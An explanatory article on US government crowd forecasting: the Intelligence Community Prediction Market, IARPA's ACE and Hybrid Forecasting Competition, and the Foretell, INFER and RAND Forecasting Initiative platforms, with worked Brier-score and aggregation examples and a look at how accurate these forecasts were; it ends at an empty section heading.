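# US government crowd forecasting after the Intelligence Community Prediction Market: the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, Foretell and INFER

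## What was the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, and what came after it?

Crowd forecasting means collecting probability estimates from many people on the same question and combining them into one. The Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), which ran from 2010 to 2020, was a crowd forecasting exchange where US intelligence staff staked points, not money, on questions about world events. No other programme formally replaced it when its funding ran out, but two later efforts pursued the same idea. One was the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC), a research programme on combining human and machine forecasts. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the intelligence community's research funding agency, paid for it. The other was a public website that opened as Foretell, became INFER and closed in 2026 as the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI).

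IARPA and an office under the Director of National Intelligence launched the ICPM on the intelligence community's classified network, so only government staff with access could trade. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) cites an estimate of 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. The estimate comes from a 2018 presentation, so the final total was presumably higher.

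### Markets and polls

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on outcomes, and the price serves as an estimate of the probability. Suppose a contract pays one point if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a set date, and it trades at 0.60. A trader who puts the chance at 75% expects to gain 0.15 points per contract and buys, which pushes the price up, while a trader who puts it at 40% sells, which pushes the price down.

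The method depends on having enough traders. SciCast, another IARPA-funded market, had about 200 active users a month, and the top 15 accounted for a third of the activity, as Keegan Hamilton reported in Washingtonian in January 2015. A classified market has the further handicap that it cannot recruit from the public. The usual remedy is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and moves its price after every purchase. The ICPM used a common version called the logarithmic market scoring rule, according to technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review posted under two forum usernames and the name of a research consultancy. If traders hold Y contracts on "yes" and N on "no", the rule sets the price of "yes" at

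e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)),

where b is a constant that the operator chooses. With b at 100 and equal holdings the price is 0.50, and someone who then buys 50 "yes" contracts moves it to about 0.62. A larger b makes the price harder to move.

In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly instead of trading, and a formula combines their answers. This is easier for participants, who don't need to understand market prices. Organisers can also score each person's forecasts and later give more weight to accurate forecasters.

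### The Brier score

Polls need a rule for scoring those stated beliefs, and the usual one is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, added up over the possible answers. On a yes/no question it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). A forecaster who gives 70% to an event has also given 30% to its not happening. If the event happens, the score is

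(0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

If it does not happen, the same forecast scores 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. A 50% forecast scores 0.5 either way.

The squaring is what makes honesty the best policy. Take a forecaster who believes the chance is p but reports r. The expected score is

p × 2(1 − r)² + (1 − p) × 2r² = 2p(1 − p) + 2(r − p)².

The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, which the forecaster can't control. The second is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when r equals p. Someone who believes 70% and reports it expects a score of 0.42. Reporting 90% to look decisive raises that to 0.50, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.60. Absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, rewards exaggeration, because the same forecaster expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 70% but only 0.30 from reporting 100%.

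The guarantee weakens when organisers average a forecaster's daily scores over the time a question is open, as technicalities and colleagues point out. A question such as "will X happen by June?" closes early if X happens. Each day's forecast then counts for more of the average than if the question had run to June, so forecasters gain by leaning towards "yes".

### How polls became the usual method

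IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme, which ran from 2010 to 2015, did most to shift the field from markets to polls. Five research teams recruited thousands of volunteers, who answered about 100 questions a year, and each team sent its combined forecasts to an independent evaluator every day. The official case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, puts the target at a 50% improvement over the unweighted average of a comparison group. After two years the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, had reached about 70%, more than the other four teams' improvements combined. Its one-hour training class made individuals about 10% more accurate. It put its most accurate 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", into teams of their own. Its algorithms gave more weight to people with good records, then extremized the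 result by moving it closer to 0% or 100%, so an average of 70% might become 90%. The reasoning is that averaging produces overcautious forecasts because each person has only part of the evidence.

Good Judgment also compared markets and polls directly. In the experiment reported in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to one or the other and collected forecasts on 261 events over two seasons. The market price was more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. Polls whose members worked in teams beat the market once the researchers favoured recent forecasts and accurate forecasters and recalibrated the result. Their lead was largest in the early days of questions that stayed open for a long time. An organiser who only plans to average the poll forecasts would therefore do better to run a market.

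### How accurate was the ICPM?

The main public test of the ICPM compared it with the intelligence community's own written reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, drew 99 questions from 41 reports that analysts had published between October 2012 and May 2014, and the market's administrators posted them on the market. The reports gave their forecasts in words, such as "moderate confidence" that a country would see more violence, so five experienced analysts who did not trade on the market read the reports and estimated the probability that each forecast seemed to imply, with at most four analysts per question. The mean absolute error was 0.302 for the market and 0.416 for the reports.

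Traders' newer information probably explains only a small part of the gap. They had it because the questions were posted at least 13 days after the reports came out. If it were responsible for the gap, the market's lead should have been larger on questions posted later, but the lead was 0.170 on questions posted within 35 days of publication and 0.017 on those posted after more than 50. When the readers adjusted the reports' implied probabilities for current events, the reports' error fell only to 0.394.

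The readers are a more serious worry. On 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader, their interpretations of the same text differed by 50 percentage points or more. Mandel (2019) criticized the study in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*. According to technicalities and colleagues, one of Mandel's points was that the readers' accuracy in their own forecasts correlated at 0.98 with the accuracy of the probabilities they read into the reports. The correlation is across only five people, but it suggests that a report's score depended heavily on who read it.

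The market was not especially accurate in absolute terms either. Of the 15 events it gave a 60% to 80% chance, four happened. By Stastny and Lehner's counts, about 18 of the 99 events took place, so someone who answered 0% to every question would have had an absolute error of about 0.18, lower than that of either the market or the reports. This is partly because absolute error rewards that kind of exaggeration, and the market also beat the reports on Brier scores. Still, the result supports only the modest claim that the market did better than one reading of the reports, on questions where both did rather badly.

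A better-known comparison is between the ICPM and the Good Judgment Project. Mellers told Washingtonian she had heard that the superforecasters were roughly 30% more accurate than their counterparts in government, without access to classified information. technicalities and colleagues traced the figure to a study by Goldstein and colleagues, which compared the ICPM with Good Judgment's best aggregation method. That method drew on ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters, and the researchers picked it after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it. When Good Judgment's volunteers traded in a market of their own, they did about as well as the intelligence staff did in theirs, even though the staff could read classified information. Much of the 30% therefore seems to come from the way Good Judgment combined its forecasts.

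### Why it ended

The ICPM closed because no agency would keep running it. According to Samotin and colleagues, the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the intelligence community's joint assessments, took charge of the market and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside a research agency's mandate, and the funding expired in 2020. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market. A later section discusses the reasons for this neglect, which also matter for the platforms that followed.

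### The company behind the software

Adam Siegel and Nathan Kontny, two former Accenture consultants, founded Inkling Markets, now Cultivate Labs, in 2006 to sell prediction market software, mostly to large companies. Early on, the Mitre Corporation, a nonprofit that manages research centres for the Defense Department and other agencies, called Siegel to invite him to a meeting. IARPA officials had initiated the contact. Siegel would not tell Washingtonian what they had discussed, saying, "I can't confirm that it's even happening."

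By 2026, Sasha Ingber had reported in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* that Cultivate Labs wrote the software that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence used for its prediction market.

### Two lines of descent

Software is thus one documented link between the ICPM and what followed. According to RAND's archive of the closed public platform, Cultivate Labs built and operated the platform, which began as Foretell and later became INFER and then RFI. By the archive's count, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts, about the same scale as the ICPM, though anyone could join the public platform.

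On the research side, the documented link is Seth Goldstein. His official IARPA biography, *Dr. Seth Goldstein*, lists him as a technical adviser on ACE who later managed the HFC while co-managing the ICPM.

The link in methods is looser. The public platform asked for probabilities directly, combined them and ranked people by Brier score relative to the crowd, much as an ACE team would have done. The methods are clearly similar, but that does not mean one program handed them to the other. The HFC also started from these methods, since IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* page uses the best human-only systems as the benchmark for success.

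| Date | Line | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Forerunners | The ICPM opens and IARPA launches ACE |
| 2015 | Forerunners | ACE ends |
| 2017 | Research | The HFC begins |
| May 2020 | Research | The HFC completes its research |
| 2020 | Forerunners | Funding for the ICPM expires |
| 2020 | Platform | Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opens Foretell |
| January 2022 | Platform | Foretell ends; INFER succeeds it under the University of Maryland's ARLIS laboratory and Cultivate Labs |
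| 2024 | Platform | INFER moves to RAND and becomes RFI |
| 2026 | Platform | RAND closes RFI and leaves a read-only archive |

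## Did adding machine forecasts make the crowd more accurate?

Adding machine forecasts probably made the crowd more accurate, but not by much. The best-documented entrant in the HFC's main trial, held in 2019, was SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events), a system built by a team led from the University of Southern California. SAGE's best entry had a Brier score about 10% lower than the best entry that used human forecasts alone. About a third of that gain came from a better formula for combining the human forecasts, and a good part of the rest may have come from a larger crowd.

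### The competition and its rules

Statistical models can forecast any number of questions with little extra effort, but they need past data. People can also forecast one-off events, though their time is limited. *HFC Proposers' Day* (Goldstein 2016), a slide presentation for possible contractors, set the goal of substantially exceeding the accuracy of ACE's best methods over four years. The plan called for 350 to 500 questions a year, more than three times as many as in ACE, so that teams would have to ration human attention and leave much of the forecasting to machines. It ruled out entries that used only people or only models, on the grounds that intelligence agencies would always keep an analyst involved.

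USC, the defence contractor Raytheon BBN Technologies and the research company HRL Laboratories each led a team that won a contract in 2017 (Intelligence Community News, *IARPA launches Hybrid Forecasting Competition*). Raytheon (2018) valued its contract at $14.5 million. HRL's proposed system, MATRICS, relied on incentives to keep forecasters from dropping out (HRL Laboratories, *HRL Researchers Receive IARPA Award for Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, 2017). IARPA's closing summary lists only Raytheon and USC as lead contractors, so HRL may have left early. Mitre, Cultivate Labs and Good Judgment Inc, which grew out of the Good Judgment Project, ran the tests.

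The machine forecasts had to come from an automated system. Teams could fix bugs, but they could not choose data or tune a model by hand for a particular question. They sometimes learned of a new data source only a couple of hours before the questions that depended on it opened. These constraints made the models worse than a statistician's best effort would have been, but they suited the programme's purpose, since a system that needed a statistician for every question could not have covered hundreds of them.

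### The 2018 trial

The first trial ran from March to September 2018. Beger and Ward, who had supplied one team's forecasting models, analysed it in *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (2018). The trial had three groups: one saw only the question, another also saw a chart of past data, and the third saw the question, the chart and a model's forecast. Volunteers were less active than expected, so in May the organisers began adding paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They put these workers only in the first and third groups, so the second group was made up entirely of volunteers.

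Volunteers had an average Brier score of 0.32, the models 0.39 and the paid workers 0.43. The models' better score than the paid workers seems to come from the mix of questions, because on the 49 questions that had a model forecast, the paid workers scored 0.38 or 0.39, depending on their group, about the same as the models.

Seeing a chart seemed to improve people's forecasts slightly, and seeing a model's forecast seemed to make them slightly worse. Both effects are doubtful. The chart-only volunteers also beat the others on questions where nobody had a chart, so they may just have been better forecasters.

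The models did best on questions where someone had to count events in a raw database before they could see a trend. They scored 0.36 against the volunteers' 0.65 on killings by Boko Haram in Nigeria (lower is better), and 0.23 against 0.52 on hacking incidents, though there were only two questions of each kind. The volunteers did much better on food prices, scoring 0.12 against the models' 0.39. One likely reason is that people can use news from the current month, while a model fitted to monthly figures has no new data until the next figure comes out.

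IARPA opened a parallel contest to the public, with $200,000 in prizes. IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge* gave entrants a live feed of individual human forecasts, on mostly the same questions the HFC teams faced, and let them add any other data. The benchmark was an ACE-style combination of the human forecasts that gave extra weight to people who updated often or had taken a short training course.

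That benchmark was hard to beat. To win a main prize, entrants had to beat it on more than half of the questions they attempted. A week before the end, IARPA added half-value prizes for entrants who beat it on a third, in case too few qualified for the full prizes.

The winner, DigitalDelphi, missed a $40,000 bonus that required beating both the benchmark and the best HFC entry. BEEFERS, in second place, won a separate bonus with the same requirement, so under the contest's rules at least one outside team outscored every team IARPA was paying to do the research.

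### How SAGE worked

The second trial ran from April to November 2019 and covered 398 questions. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account. The forecasters were Mechanical Turk workers, who earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts, plus small prizes for accuracy. SAGE had 547 of them, and another 538 formed the control group, which used a separate platform without charts or model forecasts.

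About 45% of the questions concerned a single series of numbers, such as the price of gasoline in Nairobi. For these, SAGE's software found the series and fitted ARIMA, a standard statistical model that projects a series forward from its recent values and the model's own recent errors. The software then turned the projection into a probability for each possible answer. For example, if the model projects a price of 110 with a standard deviation of 5, and the errors follow a bell curve, the answer "more than 115" gets about 16%.

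The team tried 28 models, and simple ones performed best. The top model averaged ARIMA and exponential smoothing, two standard methods, and clearly beat a neural network. This was partly because complex models need many resolved questions to learn from, and there were hardly any in the first few months.

SAGE then randomly assigned its users to one of three conditions. The first showed historical data, the second added the ARIMA forecast, and the third let users switch models and adjust the forecast, though they rarely did. The third condition was based on the idea that people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's, and that some control over the machine might make them more willing to use it.

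SAGE then combined the human forecasts. It kept the most recent 40% on each question and gave the older ones among them less weight. It gave more weight to people who had good records, updated often and in small steps, or wrote longer rationales with sources and numbers.

After that came extremizing. A common formula, though not necessarily the one SAGE used, replaces a probability p with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

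When a is 2, a forecast of 70% becomes about 84%. Values of a below 1 move the forecast towards 50% instead. Extremizing is meant to correct a crowd that is too cautious. Moving from 70% to 84% lowers the Brier score from 0.18 to about 0.05 if the event happens, but raises it from 0.98 to about 1.43 if it doesn't. The change improves the average score only if events that the crowd puts at 70% happen more than about 77% of the time.

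SAGE's best entry pulled forecasts towards the middle at the start of the season, when nobody yet knew which forecasters were good, and extremized them lightly by the end. Benjamin and colleagues later concluded that this restraint distinguished their best formula for human forecasts from the others. Heavier extremizing had worked for ACE's volunteers, but it apparently did not suit a crowd of paid workers with short track records.

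Finally, SAGE added the model's forecast to the human ones. In the best entry, a model counted as eight average forecasters on questions with a data series and as four on other questions, where the models were cruder. Suppose the model says 70% and everyone else says 40%. Before any extremizing, with four people on the question, the combined forecast is

(8 × 70% + 4 × 40%) / 12 = 60%.

With forty people it is

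(8 × 70% + 40 × 40%) / 48 = 45%.

The model therefore dominates questions that few people have answered and matters little on popular ones.

### What the 2019 result shows

SAGE's best official entry had an average Brier score of 0.3065, 9.8% lower than the 0.3398 of the control group's best official entry. This difference is presumably the source of the "10 percent increase in accuracy over baseline" in IARPA's summary.

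These scores used a version of the Brier score that penalizes near misses less than distant ones when the answers have a natural order. If a question has three price ranges and the highest turns out to be right, someone who put 100% on the middle range scores 1, and someone who put 100% on the lowest scores 2. The ordinary Brier score would give both of them 2.

The gap is small compared with how much scores vary from question to question. Cohen's d, the difference divided by the typical spread, was 0.126, and the usual rule of thumb treats 0.2 as a small effect. Each side could also submit dozens of official entries, and the comparison uses the best from each side, chosen afterward. The control side had an experimental entry that scored better than its official ones, at 0.3325, and SAGE's official entry leads that one by only about 8%.

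The bigger problem is that SAGE's winning entry used the control group's forecasts as well as its own. It drew on 1,085 people, while the control entry drew on 538. Benjamin and colleagues reran the data to see where the gain came from, adding one ingredient at a time:

| What the entry used | Approximate Brier score | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Control forecasts, best control formula | 0.340 | none |
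| Control forecasts, SAGE's formula | 0.330 | 31% |
| Control and SAGE users' forecasts, SAGE's formula | 0.308 | 97% |
| The same, plus model forecasts | 0.307 | 100% |

The table's 3% figure for the models understates their contribution, because 357 of the 547 SAGE users were in the two conditions that showed model forecasts, so the models had already influenced many of the human forecasts in the third row. But the jump in that row also reflects a crowd twice the size and other features of SAGE, such as training and a system that recommended questions to each user, both of which improved accuracy in separate tests. The breakdown can't separate the effects of the models, the larger crowd and these other features.

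The comparison within SAGE is cleaner because people were randomly assigned to see model forecasts or not. On questions that the team's strongest model covered, the combined forecast of people who could see model forecasts had a Brier score 6% better than that of people who couldn't. Adding the model's own forecast to the combined forecast improved the score by another 2% to 3%. Neither improvement was statistically significant on its own.

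Individual forecasters' results are less favorable to SAGE. The scores below are adjusted for question difficulty, and lower is better. A quarter of the scores in each group were better than the figure in the last column.

| Group | Users | Mean | Median | Best-quarter cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 538 | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Historical data | 190 | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Data and model forecast | 158 | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
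| Adjustable models | 199 | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The control group, which had no charts or models, had the best mean and median scores. People with model forecasts did better only among the top scorers, and Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the forecasts help skilled forecasters but not average ones. This is plausible, since knowing when to ignore a model takes some skill. However, scores were also most spread out in the group that saw a fixed model forecast, so the models may partly have made people bolder, which helped some and hurt others.

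Adding models to a crowd probably helps a little, although this trial was too noisy to establish it. On the 153 questions where the team could compare them directly, the two main models beat the average human forecast and came close to the best combination of human forecasts. The models and humans also tended to do well on different questions, since the correlation between the best model's scores and the best human combination's was only 0.3. When two sources are about equally good and make different mistakes, averaging them cancels some of the errors.

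### Covering more questions with the same people

Benjamin and colleagues argue that the real benefit of adding machine forecasts is handling more questions without recruiting more people. To simulate a crowd spread over more questions, they removed a random share of users and recalculated the combined forecasts. Accuracy fell as they removed more users, but it fell less when the combined forecasts included the models, as one would expect from the weighting rule.

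They also simulated ways to ration people's effort. Using every forecast gave a Brier score of 0.397. Dropping the worst performers as results came in and capping the number of forecasts on popular questions gave 0.375 with only 38% of the forecasts. Discarding 38% of the forecasts at random worsened the score slightly, to 0.402. The reduction in forecasts is impressive, but it comes from managing people better, and a platform with no models could do the same.

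This case for hybrid forecasting is more convincing than the one about accuracy, though it rests on simulations run afterwards, and the team considers the size of the benefit an open question. The benefit also depends on good data, but some sources revised their past figures and others needed conversions that introduced errors. The team had tried to cover as many questions as possible and concluded that it should have covered fewer and checked them more carefully. Following that advice would make hybrid forecasting harder to scale, because people have to check the data.

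The result was disappointing against IARPA's original goal, which was to improve substantially on ACE's methods. Benjamin and colleagues call their improvement modest. The programme ended after nearly three years instead of the planned four.

### How machines compare with people now

Researchers still use the HFC's data. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested a simple rule for yes-or-no decisions: ask one person and one machine, accept the answer if they agree, and let a second person decide if they don't. If people are right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and their errors are independent, the rule is right with probability

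hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m.

If people and the machine are each right 60% of the time, the hybrid rule is right 64.8% of the time, the same as a majority vote of three people. The vote needs an average of 2.48 human judgments if the third person votes only to break a tie, while the hybrid rule needs 1.48.

On 52 HFC questions answered by 111 people, the hybrid rule was more accurate than the majority vote and used 28% fewer human judgments, but the machine alone was more accurate than both. This is compatible with the SAGE result, in which the best human combination stayed slightly ahead of the models, because that combination drew on a large crowd and weighted people by skill, while Berger and colleagues compared the machine with individuals and with small groups whose members had equal votes.

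The HFC's results are a poor guide to what AI can add today. SAGE's main models extended a single series of numbers and did not use news or other text. Current AI forecasters use large language models that search for information, break a question into parts and reason about it.

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from economic and conflict data much like the HFC's, and others came from prediction platforms, including RAND's. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them, so the human side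 of the comparison is dated.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a comparison using new human forecasts, with a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. The best human forecasters still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. The choice of bots also matters a great deal. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

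Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. He considers its performance still unsettled on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Those are often the most important questions for someone choosing a policy.

These contests don't test the HFC's own question, whether people and machines do better together. Berger and colleagues offer a little evidence from 422 ForecastBench questions, on which a language model alone beat their hybrid rule. The human input was only one or two individuals' judgments, so a team of superforecasters might still improve the model's forecasts.

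## How did Foretell and INFER forecast AI and emerging technology, and how well?

Foretell and INFER broke broad questions about technology policy into small ones that data or events could settle. In an early test by CSET, the crowd's average error was about half that of a trend line, but the test covered a period when the pandemic had disrupted many trends. The crowd's record on individual questions about AI and chips was mixed. It is still unclear whether the crowd was more accurate than experts, because the organisers hardly tested this.

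### Who took part

By October 2020, four months after it opened, Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students in relevant fields (Page, Aiken and Murdick, *Future Indices*, 2020). CSET analysts and outside experts proposed the topics, and forecasters could suggest questions (CSET, *Introducing Foretell*, 2020). Each question named the data that would settle it, which could take months to arrive. One question on Chinese chip imports closed on 1 January 2023 and resolved in August 2023.

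RAND took over the platform from the University of Maryland in February 2024 and renamed it that September, when RAND's own staff also began to forecast. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) counts 32,565 forecasts that year on 124 questions, from people in 66 countries. In the Pro Forecaster programme, 50 top performers worked on assigned topics each month and met privately with subject experts. RAND hired six of them to coach its analysts.

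The archive's totals of 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 published questions cover all three operators. Its questions include one that RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020) dates to 6 June 2020, two days before CSET announced Foretell, and others that ran until the start of 2026. The operators scored 298 of the 409 questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative preserved forecasts and outcomes only for those 298, so the archive lacks them for more than a quarter of the published questions.

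### How Foretell turned a scenario into numbers

Forecasting questions that resolve unambiguously are usually too narrow to interest a policymaker. Foretell therefore linked many narrow questions to a broad one, using a simplified version of a proposal by Tetlock.

CSET started with three scenarios for 2025. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", the AI industry booms while US-China relations get worse. In "Virtually Integrated", the industry booms and relations improve. In "Domestic & Securitized", relations get worse, the economy weakens and AI companies depend more on defence money. CSET left out the fourth combination, a declining industry and better relations, because the experts it consulted thought it unlikely.

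The next step was to list the trends that would come before each scenario, called predictors, and to find measurable indicators for each predictor. For rising tension between the US and China, the indicators were trade, visas for Chinese nationals, American opinion of China and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace.

CSET then made two forecasts of each indicator. One was a projection from past data by exponential smoothing, which gives the most weight to recent figures. The other came from the crowd, which could see the past data. CSET called the gap between them the trend departure and divided it by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval:

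(crowd forecast − projection) / width of the interval.

CSET reported that the projection for trade between the US and China in 2020 was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide, and that the crowd forecast $510 billion. The crowd expected a departure of (510 − 635) / 151, or about −0.8. Actual trade was $560 billion, a departure of about −0.5. Dividing by the interval's width makes departures comparable between steady and volatile series, since a $100 billion drop is more surprising in a series that rarely moves.

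Finally, CSET averaged the indicators for each predictor. In October 2020 the four indicators of tension had departures of 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0 toward more tension, which average to 0.6. Giving trade half of the total weight and the airspace flights a tenth would raise the average to 0.8.

The method did not give each scenario a probability, because Page and colleagues thought that combining the predictors would magnify errors in how they had chosen and weighted them. They concluded from the separate results that the two scenarios with rising tension were the most likely. However, the largest departure by far, 5.2 for remote software jobs, pointed to "Virtually Integrated", which they considered less likely. They therefore still weighted the predictors, but by judgement instead of calculation.

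The year 2025 looked most like the "Tense Economic-Security Balance" scenario, with an AI boom and new US controls on chip exports. This is only weak evidence for the method, since many people in 2020 would have guessed the same without a crowd forecast.

### An example: Pentagon spending on AI research

One indicator of military investment in AI was the value of the Defense Department's AI research contracts in the second half of 2020. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2020) records 109 forecasts from 83 people. Contracts counted if they had a research and development code and the data service Bloomberg Government had categorized them as AI and machine learning.

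| Value of contracts | Crowd's final forecast |
|---|---|
| Less than $200 million | 3% |
| $200–300 million | 7% |
| $300–400 million | 22% |
| $400–500 million | 35% |
| More than $500 million | 33% |

The answer was $400–500 million, the range the crowd had thought most likely. The crowd's Brier score works out to 0.59, compared with 0.80 for a forecast of 20% on every range.

The crowd's forecast also seems to have been more accurate than the trend line. In CSET's figures for Pentagon AI contracts, which appear to come from this question, the crowd expected a departure of 0.5 from the trend, and the actual departure was 0.4. Spending rose faster than past data implied, as the crowd had predicted. But the question stayed open until 7 December, more than five months into the six-month period it covered, so some forecasters may have had partial data.

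### The check on 16 indicators

That contract question was one of 16 indicators in CSET's main test of the method. Measured in units of the confidence interval, the average error was 0.28 for the crowd and 0.54 for the projection. The crowd was closer on nine indicators and the projection on two. CSET counted the other five as ties because the errors differed by less than 0.1.

Much of the crowd's lead comes from the three indicators that strayed furthest from trend: remote software jobs, visas for Chinese nationals and news articles about AI and privacy. Without them, the average error is about a quarter of the interval for the crowd and about a third for the projection.

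People forecasting in the second half of 2020 also had the advantage of knowing about the pandemic, which was not reflected in a trend line fitted to earlier data, so they needed no special skill to expect more remote software jobs than the trend implied. The crowd had no such advantage on facial recognition, where it expected funding and critical news coverage to stay on trend, but both fell.

CSET warned that the sample was small, that the forecasts covered periods of different lengths and that forecasters could still answer some questions during the period being forecast. Where that last problem looked most serious, CSET recalculated the crowd's forecast from an earlier date, and the result barely changed. The test is decent evidence that a crowd can correct a trend line after a shock, but it doesn't show whether the crowd would help in an ordinary year or whether one well-informed analyst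 would have done just as well.

### Using the crowd to settle disputes between experts

CSET's other study used the crowd for a different purpose, to arbitrate between experts who disagreed. *Just Released CSET Paper* (Page, 2022) announced it as a case study on the future of relations between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley.

CSET interviewed and surveyed 17 experts and policymakers, then divided them into optimists, who expected the relationship to improve over five years, and pessimists, who expected it to stay the same or get worse. Both groups forecast a set of indicators. The crowd forecast them too, and nearly 400 people made more than 2,700 forecasts. If the optimists and pessimists disagreed because they expected different things to happen, the crowd could act as a neutral third party.

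The difference between the two groups' forecasts was statistically significant for three indicators: the share of Americans with low confidence in the military, the revenue of the big technology companies and the value of those companies' defence contracts. The crowd agreed with the pessimists on all three.

Some disagreements were about causes, and a crowd forecast can't settle those. Nearly half of the optimists thought a stronger US technology sector would improve the relationship, and none of the pessimists did. So a forecast of lower technology revenue might make some optimists less hopeful, but it gives pessimists no reason to change their position.

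The study shows that the procedure can locate a disagreement. It measured how closely the crowd agreed with each group, but not who was right. Only 17 experts were split between the two groups, so one or two different participants could have changed the results.

### The record on AI and chips

Both CSET studies use strategic decomposition, which means breaking a broad policy question into smaller questions that can be forecast and resolved. INFER continued the practice in regular reports for government readers. The 2022 reports in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Snapshot Report Archive* include one on which countries would become more competitive in AI and another on whether the US would regain a two-generation lead in microelectronics. The focus later shifted from technology toward geopolitics, and every issue report listed from October 2023 to May 2024 is about Iran or the war in Ukraine.

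The table shows six of the scored questions. The Brier scores come from the crowd's final forecasts and do not depend on how close a wrong answer was.

| Question | Crowd's top answer | Outcome | Crowd's probability for the outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip exports to China, first half of 2021 | $4.5–5.1 billion | More than $5.7 billion | 11% | 1.02 |
| Share of the top five chip-equipment makers' 2021 revenue that came from China | 25–30% | 25–30% | 44% | 0.43 |
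| Chinese chip imports in 2022 | $380–410 billion | More than $410 billion | 36% | 0.61 |
| US rank in AI skills in 2022 | Third | Fourth or lower | 21% | 0.99 |
| Release of GPT-5 to the public in 2023 | No | No | 98% | 0.001 |
| New US export controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights, May to December 2025 | No | No | 95% | 0.005 |

The crowd underestimated the chip trade twice. In both RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports* (2020) and *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports* (2021), the answer fell in the highest range offered. The crowd did better on the equipment makers in *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing* (2020). The average score for the first four rows and the Pentagon question is 0.73. Spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored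 0.79, only slightly worse. Five questions are far too few to judge the platform by, but these results are a reason not to assume that its technology forecasts were good.

The AI skills question also shows a weakness of decomposition. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the U.S. rank in AI skills penetration in 2022?* (2022) used a ranking of countries by how common AI skills were among their LinkedIn members. Even a perfect forecast of that ranking would reveal little about which country was becoming more competitive in AI.

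The crowd seems to have done much better on the yes/no questions, but these were also easier. It gave GPT-5 a 2% chance of being released in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model*. It gave a binding federal AI law before 2026 a 1% chance in *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*. Both questions resolved "no", so someone who always answered "no" would have had a perfect score on them.

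Final forecasts also make the crowd look more accurate than it was earlier, because most of the uncertainty has gone by the end of a question. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, a page that tracks one user's forecasts, implies that the crowd put new export controls at about 55% on 9 May 2025. The crowd's forecast was down to 10% by December and finished at 5%. The May forecast, the one that could have helped someone plan for the year, would have scored about 0.6.

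New export controls on China alone would still have produced a "no", because the rules in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* did not count measures aimed at a single country.

### What the Pro Forecasters' results show

RAND's main claim about accuracy is that its Pro Forecasters consistently beat the crowd in 2024. The RAND Forecasting Initiative compared the Pros' Brier scores with the crowd's, and the Pros' relative score kept improving as questions resolved. If RAND picked the Pros for their results in earlier years, this suggests that forecasting skill lasts, as the Good Judgment Project also found.

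Comparing the Pros with the crowd is weak evidence of how good the platform was, because the Pros could have beaten the crowd even if both had done worse than RAND's analysts, a trend line or a forecaster who always expected no change.

Rankings within a topic are even weaker evidence of skill. On the AI leaderboard in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence*, from late 2024, seven of the top ten people had forecast only one question. The leader had forecast 21, so first place probably reflects some skill.

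### China's lithography machines

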